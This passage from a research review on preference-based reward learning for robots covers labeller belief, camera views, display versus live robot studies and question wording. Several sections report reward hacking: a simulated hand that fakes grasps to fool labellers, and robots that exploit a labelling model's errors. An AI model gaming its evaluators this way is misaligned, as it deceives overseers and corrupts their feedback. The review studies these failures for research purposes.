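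In the overjustification example, the robot has to put the cup on a shelf. Reaching straight in always succeeds and is worth 10, but the robot's arm hides the cup until the recording ends. The labeller thinks there is a 60% chance that the cup is standing and a 40% chance that it has fallen over, which would be worth 0, so they value the run at 6. A longer route wastes time and is worth 7, but it keeps the cup in view, so the labeller values it correctly.

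| Behaviour | True average value | Average value to the labeller | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp the cup | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the hand in front of the cup | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reach straight to the shelf, hiding the cup | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Take the longer route, cup in view | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A robot trained on these labels learns the trick in the grasping task and the longer route in the shelf task. The shelf problem would be solved if the labeller were more than 70% confident that the cup is standing, because they would then correctly prefer the direct route. Making the labeller more suspicious would not solve the grasping problem, because they would doubt real and false grasps equally. If they suspected a trick in 20% of apparent grasps, the trick would still score 8 on average, compared with 4.8 for the honest attempt.

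OpenAI's simulated hand fits the definition of deceptive inflation. There seems to be no documented robot case of overjustification, but one would be easy to miss because the robot would still complete the task, just in a slow or showy way.

### What the theory assumes

Lang and colleagues proved that if training finds a policy that is best according to the labels but not truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The comparison is with a truly best policy that is not also best according to the labels. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome or the size of the resulting loss in performance.

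The proof assumes that the same run always produces the same picture and that the policy is trained on unlimited comparisons. It also assumes a labeller who weighs the possibilities, calculates an expected value and makes only the random mistakes that the logistic formula allows. The labeller's values are fixed, and mood and tiredness have no effect. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't behave like this. They call the assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

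The theory assumes that a labeller's belief depends only on the picture and not on which policy produced it, which is more doubtful for robots. If the labeller knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the policy's average apparent value would equal its true value, and the problem would disappear. Real labellers fall between these two cases. Someone who has watched the same odd hand position 200 times may start to wonder about it, while a new contractor who sees ten clips probably will not.

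One possible remedy is to model the labeller's belief and correct for it when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this on their software examples with a simulated labeller, and it found the best behaviour in three of four cases where the ordinary method had failed. But the correction requires knowing what each labeller believes, and even that may not be enough. For example, if a labeller thinks that 80% of apparent grasps are real, their choices might imply a value of 8 for a picture of an apparent grasp. A real grasp could then be worth 10 and a false one 0, both could be worth 8, or a real one could be worth 5 and a false one 20, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 is also 8. If no other comparison separates real grasps from false ones, the labels fit all three possibilities equally well, and the last would lead the robot to fake its grasps.

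### Collisions with and without markers

A study of robots in crowds comes closer to testing hidden events on people. Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*, introduced SortCMA, which uses a person's comparisons to search directly for good program settings, without fitting a reward model. They used it to tune a simulated robot's navigation in four scenes with the recorded paths of real pedestrians. The viewer saw each scene from above.

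The researchers then recruited 150 people online to compare SortCMA's settings with three alternatives: the program's defaults, settings tuned to a hand-written score, and settings from an earlier preference-learning method. Participants first watched one robot at a time and rated how strongly they agreed that it was competent and that they were wary of it. These videos marked every collision with a pedestrian. Participants then watched all four robots in a single video and ranked them, without ties, by how they thought robots should move. The researchers left the collision markers out of this video to make it easier to watch.

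| Scene | Ratings, collisions marked | Rankings, collisions not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | SortCMA clearly best | SortCMA and the hand-written score about equal |
| Zara | All four similar | SortCMA ahead of every rival, by 68% to 91% of participants |
| Univ | SortCMA slightly ahead | 73% placed the hand-written score above SortCMA, and 69% placed the defaults above it |
| ETH | SortCMA and the hand-written score ahead of the defaults | 81% placed the defaults above SortCMA |

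In the ETH scene, participants rated SortCMA's robot above the default robot when they could see the collisions, but four out of five ranked it lower when they could not. Keselman and colleagues link the less consistent rankings to the missing collision markers. This is plausible because, viewed from above, a collision between a robot and a pedestrian on a fixed path may look like a near miss.

But other things changed along with the markers. Participants went from rating to ranking, from seeing one robot on the screen to seeing four, and from questions about competence and wariness to a question about how robots should move. Any of these changes could alter the order. In the Zara scene, the rankings separated robots that the ratings had not, and the researchers credit the ranking format with picking up finer differences. If the format had that effect in Zara, it may have contributed to the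 reversal in ETH.

All participants did the ratings before the rankings, so they had already seen each robot's collisions and may have remembered some of them while ranking. That would make the effect of removing the markers look smaller than it is.

A cleaner study would ask some people for ratings with markers and others for ratings without them, and do the same for rankings. It would also check whether the robots that rose in the rankings were the ones that had hit more people. The Bonn navigation study can't be used for this because its program discarded every run with a collision before participants saw it.

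Keselman and colleagues found that people who often skipped the ends of the videos gave different ratings from those who mostly watched to the end, and the researchers based their analysis on the 113 people in the second group. The difference is another sign that missing part of a run matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the missing footage, because the skippers may simply have been less careful.

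### What vision-language models see

Vision-language models are easier to test than people because an experimenter can show a model the same run from several cameras without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results. These results are useful to anyone who uses models as labellers, but they don't transfer directly to people.

Some systems show the model only the last frame of each run, which hides how the robot got there. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the robot's path onto that frame. It calculates where the robot's hand at each moment would appear in the image, then joins those points with a line that runs from bright yellow at the start to a darker colour at the end. GPT-4o then compares two of these pictures.

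When two runs ended in nearly identical positions, the added paths raised the share of correct preferences from 68% to 84%. A preference was correct if GPT-4o chose the run that scored higher under the simulator's built-in reward. The researchers discarded pairs on which the model had no preference, so the two percentages may not cover exactly the same pairs. The gain is still large, which makes sense because the last frame alone often has too little information to decide such a pair.

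The evidence that the paths improve the robot's performance is less clear. Success rates rose from below 50% to around 80%, but Singh and colleagues also added a term to the reward model's training that accounts for the current policy's performance. The paths, like the images they are drawn on, show depth poorly, so a hand moving straight towards the camera leaves almost no line. The researchers also mention difficulties with occlusion and unusual camera angles.

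### Wrist camera or external camera

Two studies with the same lead author reached opposite conclusions about where the camera should be. In *SOLE-R1*, GPT-5 and Gemini produced more useful rewards when given only the current and previous frames from an external view. Adding the wrist view, using it instead of the external view, or adding the first frame of the run made the robots less successful. In *ROVER*, Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025) found that the wrist view worked best for every method they tried.

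| | SOLE-R1 comparison | ROVER comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Better view | External | Wrist |
| Setting | 10 simple tasks in Meta-World, a simulator for robot arms | 27 tasks in simulated kitchens |
| Models | GPT-5 and Gemini | Mainly Gemini-1.5-Pro |
| What the model watched | New runs by a robot in training | Recorded runs, many with random errors added |
| Measure of quality | How often the trained robot succeeded | Agreement with the simulator's measure of progress, and false statements about frames |

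Both papers give occlusion as the explanation, but for different cameras. SOLE-R1 says that the gripper often blocks or dominates the wrist camera's view. ROVER suggests that its external cameras, placed to the left and right and far enough back to show the whole arm, sometimes lost sight of the object or gripper. Both explanations could be right. A kitchen has more things that can hide an arm, and a mug looks small from a camera far enough away to show the whole robot.

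The measures also suit different cameras. The simulator's progress score in ROVER depends partly on the distance between the gripper and the object. A wrist camera shows this distance well because the object looks larger as the gripper approaches. A Meta-World task succeeds when something in the scene has changed, such as a drawer now being open, and a camera further back can show this more clearly.

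Another important difference is probably that the robots in the SOLE-R1 comparison could learn to exploit the model's mistakes during training, while the recorded robots in ROVER could not adapt to them. A wrist camera might therefore give accurate scores on recordings but still be a poor choice for training. Neither study varied these factors separately, so this is a guess.

The labelling model matters as well as the camera. In tests on physical robots, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro sometimes mistook one robot for several when the external and wrist views were combined in one picture, which a person would be unlikely to do. SOLE-R1, which the researchers trained for labelling, did not have this problem. In the hand review, 9% of its errors were false reports of success. More often it missed a brief contact or could not tell whether the robot was holding an object, and it usually responded with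 a low score. Low scores are harder for the robot to exploit than false successes, though they also leave it with less to learn from.

### Newer tests of views and frames

Many developers choose an external view without testing it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), for example, the robot in one task acts on images from a camera on its gripper, while the model that scores it always receives an external view "to simplify visual assessment". The choice is sensible, but a model with an external view can still misjudge contact. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a run that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave that run 5 out of 5, but gave another robot only 2 for successfully opening a drawer.

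Most recent work on changes of viewpoint concerns the robot's policy rather than the person or model that labels its runs. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which moving the camera cut the success rate of robot policies from over 90% to below 30%. Those policies had learned to act from particular camera positions. Judging finished runs is a different task, so these results don't show how many labels would change if the camera moved.

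*CriticHack* (2026) tests more directly how much a labelling model depends on the frames it receives. It uses Robometer, a model that scores a robot's run from eight frames and a written instruction. In one simulated task, the robot had to open a particular drawer. On average, Robometer scored successful runs only slightly higher (0.64) than runs in which the robot moved the wrong drawer (0.61).

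The researchers then had the simulator redraw the same eight frames with every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position. The robot and the correct drawer stayed as they were. With Robometer unchanged, the average score for wrong-drawer runs fell to 0.19, while successful runs still scored 0.61.

They also trained robots on the altered frames in a stacking task with a decoy cube. Three training runs ended with 102 to 106 successes in 128 trials and no stacks with the wrong cube. When the simulator redrew the frames without moving anything back, three runs ended with 47 to 91 wrong stacks, so the redrawing itself did not cause the improvement. The method depends on a simulator that can restore and redraw any moment of a run and on knowing which objects the robot should have left alone, neither of which a camera pointed at a physical robot provides.

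## From screen or headset to a robot in the room

A robot trained on answers given through a screen or headset will eventually drive past people in person, and they may judge the physical robot differently from the one they were shown. Repeating the video can't settle this question of validity. The navigation study by de Heuvel and colleagues had no physical-robot condition, so it can't show which of its three interfaces is most accurate.

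Researchers in human-robot interaction have compared robots shown on displays with physical robots for about twenty years, mainly because live trials are slow and expensive. They have mostly collected ratings or measured distances and rarely asked people to choose between two runs, so applying their results to preference labels requires some inference.

### Approach directions, live and on video

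For their study *Methodological Issues in HRI*, Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006) rented an apartment so that participants would not feel they were in a laboratory. A wheeled PeopleBot robot brought a snack to each of 42 people from several directions. Half sat and then stood in an open space, and the other half sat at a table and stood against a wall. Everyone met the robot in person and also watched videos of the same approaches, with an actor in the participant's place. The videos began with a view of the whole scene and switched to the actor's viewpoint as the robot came close.

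Comfort ratings were similar in the two formats. People standing against the wall were least comfortable when the robot drove straight at them, rating this 3.33 out of 5 live and 3.62 on video, while approaches from the front left and front right scored between 4.05 and 4.29. People at the table liked approaches from behind least in both formats. Each person's live and video ratings correlated for most approach directions, so someone who was uneasy on video tended to be uneasy in the room.

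Ratings of efficiency matched less well. On video, people at the table rated approaches from the front as more efficient than those from behind, but live ratings did not differ significantly by direction. The video showed the robot's whole path, which may have made a detour behind the chair more obvious. Only ratings of the approach from the right rear differed significantly between formats (p = 0.03), and because the study included at least sixteen such tests, that result could easily be chance.

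An earlier pilot, *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, had only 15 participants but counted how many gave the same answer in the live and video trials. The robot brought each participant a television remote control from the front, left or right. The final column below, calculated from the pilot's counts, shows how often live and video answers would match by chance, given how popular each answer was in each format.

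| Judgement | Same answer live and on video | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Most preferred direction | 8 of 14 (57%) | 44% |
| Least preferred direction | 11 of 13 (85%) | 74% |
| Speed: too slow, about right or too fast | 13 of 15 (87%) | 47% |

The 85% agreement on the least preferred direction is weak evidence that video captures differences between people, because nearly everyone disliked the frontal approach and most answers would have matched anyway. Video clearly captured such differences only in judgements of speed. Agreement on whether the robot stopped too close, too far away or about right ranged from 60% to 80%, depending on the direction. With so few participants, one person changes each figure by about seven percentage points.

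Woods and colleagues found no significant difference between live and video in the directions people preferred. Six of the 14 people changed their answer between formats, but the changes cancelled out exactly, so in both formats seven preferred the right, six the left and one the front. The test measures whether changes lean one way, and these did not. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled answers would learn much the same from either format, but a model of one person's preferences could easily be wrong for that person. The researchers thought most of those who switched between left and right had no strong preference to begin with.

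### How much space people want

Distance is harder to judge than direction on a display, and the studies disagree about how much this matters. In *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred to be closer to a physical robot than to a virtual one in a headset. The virtual robot also caused more discomfort, which could explain the extra distance. Changing how familiar the virtual room looked made little difference. The robot was Pepper, a humanoid, according to Li's (2018) thesis on the same comparison, *Comparing human-robot proxemics between virtual reality and the real world*.

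The project page *Human-Robot Proxemics* describes the opposite result. Participants did an approach task in a real room and in a virtual copy of it, where they had a virtual body. They kept similar distances in both, with an average minimum of 0.4 metres. Seeing one's own body makes distances in a headset easier to estimate, so the virtual body may have helped, but the experiment did not vary it.

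The difference may also shrink with practice. In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) had 30 people follow a robot guide around a small art gallery, ten with a physical robot, ten in a headset and ten using a monitor and gamepad. On the way to the first painting, the three groups followed at average distances of 0.74, 0.98 and 1.98 metres. At the painting itself, the monitor group stood 87 centimetres farther from the robot than the physical group did, and the headset group 11 centimetres farther. At the fifth painting, the gaps were 12 centimetres for the monitor group and 1 centimetre for the headset group.

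Some of the monitor group's extra distance came from the gamepad and the narrow view on screen. One participant said they had been unsure how to use the gamepad, and two said they had stayed back to fit both the robot and the painting on the screen. A labeller watching recordings doesn't steer, so only the narrow view would affect them. Labellers might also adjust more slowly than the gallery visitors, who could move around and learn where the robot would stop. With ten people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences that remained at the end.

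A shift in preferred distance can reverse some comparisons without changing others. Suppose a person always chooses the run whose passing distance is closer to their ideal, and that this ideal is 0.74 metres beside the physical robot and 0.98 metres in a headset, two of the following distances from the gallery. The person chooses the farther pass when the midpoint between the two passes is below their ideal, and the nearer pass when it is above. Passes at 0.3 and 0.8 metres have a midpoint of 0.55, so the person chooses 0.8 in both settings. Passes at 0.7 and 1.1 metres have a midpoint of 0.9, so the person chooses 0.7 beside the robot but 1.1 in the headset.

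A person's choice between two distances changes from headset to room only when the midpoint of the pair lies between their ideal distances in the two settings. Answers given in a headset could therefore be right for most pairs and still teach the robot the wrong distance, because the wrong answers fall on the pairs that show where the ideal lies.

### Predicting one person's distance

The gallery study used different people in each condition, so it can't show whether one person's answer on a display predicts that person's answer in the room. Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues tested this with 25 students in *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (2024). Each student sat in a conference room while a robot approached repeatedly from different angles. In one condition, a tablet added a virtual Kuri, a small home robot, to a live picture of the room, and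 the student pressed a button to stop it at the most comfortable distance. In the other, a physical Kuri approached and the student said "stop".

The gap between a student's average stopping distances in the two conditions ranged from zero to almost a metre, even after the researchers removed outliers. The procedure may explain some of this difference. A researcher drove the physical robot by remote control at 0.33 metres per second, so stopping it half a second late would bring it 17 centimetres closer. The physical robot also started from the far end of a two-metre line, which limited how much space anyone could ask for.

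The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimates a person's physical stopping distances from their virtual ones. They tested it on participants whose virtual and physical distances differed widely, and it reduced the difference by 58% to 88%. These participants had the most room for improvement, so a typical person would probably benefit less. The result still suggests that engineers could correct answers collected on a display if they also collected some beside the physical robot.

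Nigro and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict how uncomfortable a person would be with the robot at a given position. Adjusting the network to each person's answers reduced its average error from 16.4 to 12.0 points on a 100-point scale. Both the training and test answers came from the tablet, so this shows only that the network learned the preferences people expressed on the tablet. In the test, no physical Kuri used the network to decide where to stop.

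### Watching a robot and working with one

Distance may matter less to someone watching a robot interact with another person. In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) showed 120 people a conversation of about four and a half minutes between an actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid. Each person saw it live, in a headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The researchers filmed the scene from where a live viewer would sit, so the viewpoint was the same in every condition. They analysed 119 sets of answers.

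The live scene felt most immediate, at 4.88 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.48 in the headset, 3.86 in 3D and 3.43 on the ordinary screen. But the format had no significant effect on how eerie or likeable people found the robot, or on whether they would buy one. Participants rated the robot as more human-like live (3.53) than in the headset (2.91). The study was large enough to detect only medium or large effects, so it could have missed smaller ones. The robot, Roboy, stayed on a stool throughout, so the study has little bearing on robots that drive towards people.

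The display mattered more in a study where people worked with robots. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, asked 28 people to protect computer servers in two buildings with help from patrolling TurtleBots. Half did this on a university campus and half in an on-screen copy of it, where they moved at their measured walking speed. The two groups reported significantly different workloads. Interviews and comments during the task also suggested that the groups differed in strategy, in how they thought the robots worked and in the kind of trust they placed in them.

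Mara's participants watched and Dallas's took part, but the studies also differed in robot, task and measure, so they are weak evidence that the person's role caused the difference. In their pilot, Woods and colleagues similarly suspected that video might become less suitable as people interact more with the robot. If so, video would be better suited to labelling how a robot passes bystanders than how it hands tools to a colleague, because a labeller watching a clip of the handover is not the person reaching for the tool.

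### Why a display might change the answer

A physical robot can hit someone, but the robot in the gallery simulations could pass through a participant's body. Plomin and colleagues note that knowing this may have affected how close people stood. Li and colleagues found that people needed more space to feel comfortable with a robot in a headset than with a physical one, although a lower sense of risk should, on its own, have the opposite effect. Something else, such as the virtual robot's appearance or an error in judging its distance, must have outweighed any effect of lower perceived risk in their experiment.

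They also tested spatial sound, which seems to come from a particular place, but its effect was not a simple increase or decrease in distance. Sound could matter most when a robot is behind someone, since motor noise may then be the only sign of where it is.

The participant's own body also matters. In the Hertfordshire pilot, some people stretched out their legs, and the robot's safety system stopped it at their feet, too far away for them to reach the remote control. These participants usually rated the stopping distance as too far. In the video, the robot approached an actor, so the viewer's legs had no effect on where it stopped.

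To isolate one of these causes, researchers would need to change it while keeping the rest of the scene the same. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) takes a step toward this for assembly work. People solve the same tasks with a robot in a laboratory and in a simulation, and a "traffic light" regulates their speed in both, so that differences in speed between using a mouse and using their hands are not mistaken for differences in strategy.

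### Using the physical robot as the standard

Researchers don't appear to have published a study that collects people's preferences on a display, trains a policy on them, and then has the same people judge a physical robot running that policy. Until someone does this, engineers have to decide which questions a display can answer. Video seems reasonable for learning what most people dislike, such as a robot driving straight at them, and for judging speed. It is much less reliable for learning how many centimetres of space a particular person wants, or for choices that people care little about, such as left or right. These studies didn't test judgements of grip force, which is especially hard to show in a picture.

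The findings on distance also suggest another reading of the Bonn navigation study, in which participants seemed more willing to accept wide routes in the headset than on video. If people want more space from a virtual robot than from a real one, as Li and colleagues found, labels collected in the headset could make a robot keep farther away than bystanders need. The video answers might then better reflect what people want from the real robot. This is speculative, because Li and colleagues measured distances to a humanoid, while the Bonn participants judged a small wheeled robot driving past.

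Answers given beside a physical robot are a better standard, but they also have problems. An operator stayed in the room during the Hertfordshire trials, which participants in earlier pilots had said reassured them, but people who meet a delivery robot in a corridor may have no operator nearby. Live answers also contain mistakes, so a fair comparison needs repeated queries in both settings.

*Vid2Real HRI* (2024) shows how to match video and in-person studies closely. Its researchers ran an online video study, then took a physical robot to the place where they had filmed the videos. Participants started at the same point and walked in the same direction as in the videos, while a hidden operator made the robot repeat its filmed behaviour. Researchers could test preference labels in this way by showing each person the same pairs of runs on a display and in the room, training a policy on each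 set of answers, and asking that person to judge both policies on the physical robot.

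## The wording of the question and what the labeller is told

A labeller who can see everything that matters still has to decide what "better" means. Suppose a delivery van picks up a small bonus in one clip, and in another it earns nothing but gets closer to its destination. Someone judging what happened in the clips would choose the first, while someone judging how sensibly the van drove might choose the second. Both the wording of the question and what the labeller heard beforehand can favour one reading.

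### Partial return and regret

The formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which most later work has kept, assumes that people compare the total reward in each segment. For a segment $\sigma$ of $n$ steps, this total, called the partial return, is $\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t)$.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge a segment by its regret, or how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. Write $V^*(s)$ for the most reward that the robot can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the most it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. Then

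$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each term is zero if the robot took a best action and positive if it did not. When every action has a predictable result, the terms in the middle cancel and leave

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\big[\text{partial return}(\sigma)+V^*(s_n)\big]$$

A segment's regret is the best total reward available at its start, minus the best total still possible once it has ended. The chance of preferring A to B is again a logistic function, but of B's regret minus A's.

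*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a van on a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the task. Suppose the goal is six moves away, so the best total is 50 − 6 = 44. One clip shows a three-move detour to collect a coin, and the other shows three moves straight towards the goal.

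| | Detour for the coin | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 5 | 3 |
| Best reward still available | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Best possible total | 43 | 44 |
| Regret | 1 | 0 |

The detour is one point ahead on partial return, so the partial return model gives a 73% chance that the labeller prefers it, while the regret model gives the same chance to the direct path, which is one point ahead on regret. Two people who value coins, moves and the goal identically could therefore give opposite labels if one judges by partial return and the other by regret.

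A mismatch can teach the robot something false. If the labeller judges by regret and the engineer fits a partial-return model, the direct clip has to get the higher total reward. Fitting could do this by valuing the coin at −1, and the robot would then avoid coins that lay on its way.

Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences on a delivery task of this kind and found that regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. Reward functions fitted with the regret model also led to better policies. They also proved that if preferences follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The partial return model doesn't guarantee this, because adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the preferences it predicts between segments of equal length. Such a constant was one possible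 explanation for the slow policy in the navigation study. If the constant is large enough, the best policy for the robot is never to reach its goal.

Regret has drawbacks too. It assumes that people recognise the best action, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. It is also harder to fit, because $V^*$ changes whenever the estimated reward does. An engineer might therefore prefer to keep the simpler formula and get labellers to follow it. Knox and colleagues already suspected that people could express either kind of preference and that training or the interface could influence which one they gave.

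### Showing or teaching the criterion

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this suspicion with people recruited online. Participants first learned the rules of the delivery game by driving the van. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the game, and lost more points on brick roads than on ordinary ones. They then compared pairs of short paths, most three moves long.

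The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate which path each criterion favoured and count how often people chose it. Nobody can do this for an ordinary robot task, because the labeller's reward function is unknown. The researchers also fitted reward functions to batches of the labels and checked how often the resulting policy achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. All the experiments used grid worlds instead of robots.

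In the first experiment, everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of paths. One group of 39 people saw each path's score (its partial return), and another group of 43 saw its "opportunity cost" (its regret). A control group of 42 saw only the paths. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but the labels in both groups shifted strongly towards the path that the displayed number favoured. Showing these numbers requires knowing the reward function in advance, so the researchers present the method only as a proof of concept.

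Part of that shift may come from the choice of pairs. One path ended early, for instance at the destination, in 46% of the pairs labelled by the partial-return group, 41% of those labelled by the regret group and 21% of those labelled by the control group. A path that earns 50 points at once may make a pair easier to judge and its label easier to predict. In the training experiment, the researchers removed this problem by giving every condition the same 500 pairs.

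That second experiment had ten people per condition, each labelling 50 pairs. Participants in the partial-return condition learned to calculate the "score so far", and those in the regret condition learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score". Both groups practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and received warnings about the wrong way to choose. The control group learned the game but no rule for choosing.

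| What changed | Intended criterion | People (changed/control) | Matching labels, control | Matching labels, changed | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
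| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question only, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question only, random tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

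A label "matches" if the person chose the path that the intended criterion favours. The last column gives the researchers' reading of their performance curves, without a statistical test.

Training worked for both criteria, but the trained participants were also asked a different final question. They had to say which path had the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score", while the control group said which path they preferred. The trained groups were therefore doing a calculation they had just practised, so it is not surprising that their answers changed.

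People trained on partial return followed that formula much more closely than the control group did, but their labels produced worse reward functions when the researchers fitted the same formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weakness that Knox and colleagues had proved, because few of the randomly generated pairs compared a path that reached the destination with one that didn't. The results improved when they added 50 artificial pairs that made this comparison. They conclude that all the training led to better rewards, but they list this case as a failure in their summary table.

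For the transfer test, participants learned a criterion in the delivery game and then labelled paths in a space game with different rewards. Only the training on partial return carried over. Participants trained on regret found it harder to stay focused and rated themselves worse at working out the answer, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them. Regret training also had less room to help, because the control group already followed regret about 73% of the time. The rewards learned from the regret group's labels were still better than those learned from the control group's, even though the regret group's labels matched regret no more often. This suggests that differences in the last column can have causes other than the intended one.

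### Changing only the question

Training takes time and needs a task in which people can do the sums. Rewording the question costs almost nothing. In the third experiment, all participants had the same instructions as the earlier control group and then answered one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the control.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" aimed at partial return.
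- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" aimed at regret.

The researchers had drafted candidates themselves and voted on them. One rejected version asked which path an expert would be more likely to take.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%, a statistically significant increase. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect on agreement with regret, which fell slightly from 69.9% to 68.7%, although the summary table shows a small improvement. A second measure, based on how probable the labels were under the regret formula, improved slightly, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.69). The simplest explanation is that people asked which path they prefer already think about decisions. Even people asked about immediate outcomes still gave some weight to where the van ended up.

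The significant result is also less secure than it looks, because the tests treated the labels as independent. All the labels in each condition came from nine people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If people's individual rates of agreement had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gap of 10.4 points would be 2.2 standard errors, just enough for significance with groups of nine. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be 1.5 standard errors, which is not enough.

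Exclusions add to the uncertainty. The researchers removed 33 of this experiment's 60 participants for failing checks of understanding or attention. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways besides what they had been told.

A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place on the grid. When luck affects the outcome, regret differs from a third criterion, the change in expected return, which counts how things actually turned out. Buying a lottery ticket that wins scores well on the change in expected return, but it has positive regret because it was a poor decision. To elicit preferences based on this third criterion, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The wording had no significant effect on agreement with that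 criterion, but it made the labels significantly more probable under the regret formula. With the question written for regret, agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, but the difference was not significant.

Researchers who had spent years on these distinctions therefore could not reliably predict the effects of their own wording. An engineer who rewrites a question for robot clips should expect the same difficulty, and would have no known reward function to check the result against.

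### Whether steering creates the preference

One objection is that this manufactures preferences. If a company teaches its labellers to choose the path with the higher score so far, the data seem to record the company's rule and not what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods don't change a person's reward function, only how the person turns it into a choice.

The coin example shows how this could be true. A labeller asked about immediate outcomes chooses the detour. From this and other answers, a reward model that adds up rewards can learn that a coin is worth 1, each move subtracts 1 and the goal is worth 50. The robot then plans its whole route with those values and correctly drives straight to the goal, because the detour would lower its total. Different wordings can therefore lead to the same behaviour if the engineer fits the formula the labeller used. If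 the engineer fitted regret to the same answers, the robot would learn that the detour was the better decision.

However, the experiments don't show that people's values stay unchanged. Participants had learned the game's rewards from the researchers minutes earlier, so they had no longstanding views about coins or sheep. A person judging how close a robot should pass may have no exact trade-off in mind, and a question about "decision-making" could influence the one they settle on. Researchers could test this by asking differently worded questions about the same robot runs, then having each person judge the policies trained on the answers.

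Labellers may also disagree with the rule they have to apply. On a seven-point scale from "always disagreed" to "always agreed", people trained on regret gave their rule an average of 6.3, while those trained on partial return gave theirs 4.2. The second group often chose paths they did not personally think were better. That may be acceptable in a measurement procedure, but presenting such labels as the participants' opinions would be misleading.

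A narrow question can also stop labellers from warning of danger. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash when the clip ends, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because the crash has not happened yet, so a labeller who judged by partial return would have to prefer it. That does no harm if other clips show the crash and the labellers reject them. If the dataset has no such clips, the reward model is trained without the warning that a labeller judging the car's decisions would have given.

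### What the labeller thinks the robot can do

Regret compares the robot with one that always takes the best action. People may have a less capable robot in mind. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proposed a preference model that includes the labeller's belief about how the robot will behave after training. Leaving out discounting and a scaling constant, it gives each segment the score

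$$D(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[Q^{b}(s_t,a_t)-V^{b}(s_t)\big]$$

and applies the usual logistic formula to the difference between two scores. $V^b$ and $Q^b$ are the rewards to expect if the robot follows $b$, the policy that the labeller imagines. When $b$ is a perfect policy, $D$ is simply regret with a minus sign, and the formula becomes the regret model again.

Their main example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. To put numbers on it, suppose the cliff road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −50 if the car falls, while the inland road is always worth 6. If the labeller thinks the car will fall with probability $p$, the cliff road is worth $10-60p$ to them. Treating the choice of road as one decision gives these predictions:

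| Chance of falling that the labeller assumes | Value of the cliff road | Chance of preferring the cliff road |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 98% |
| 5% | 7 | 73% |
| 10% | 4 | 12% |

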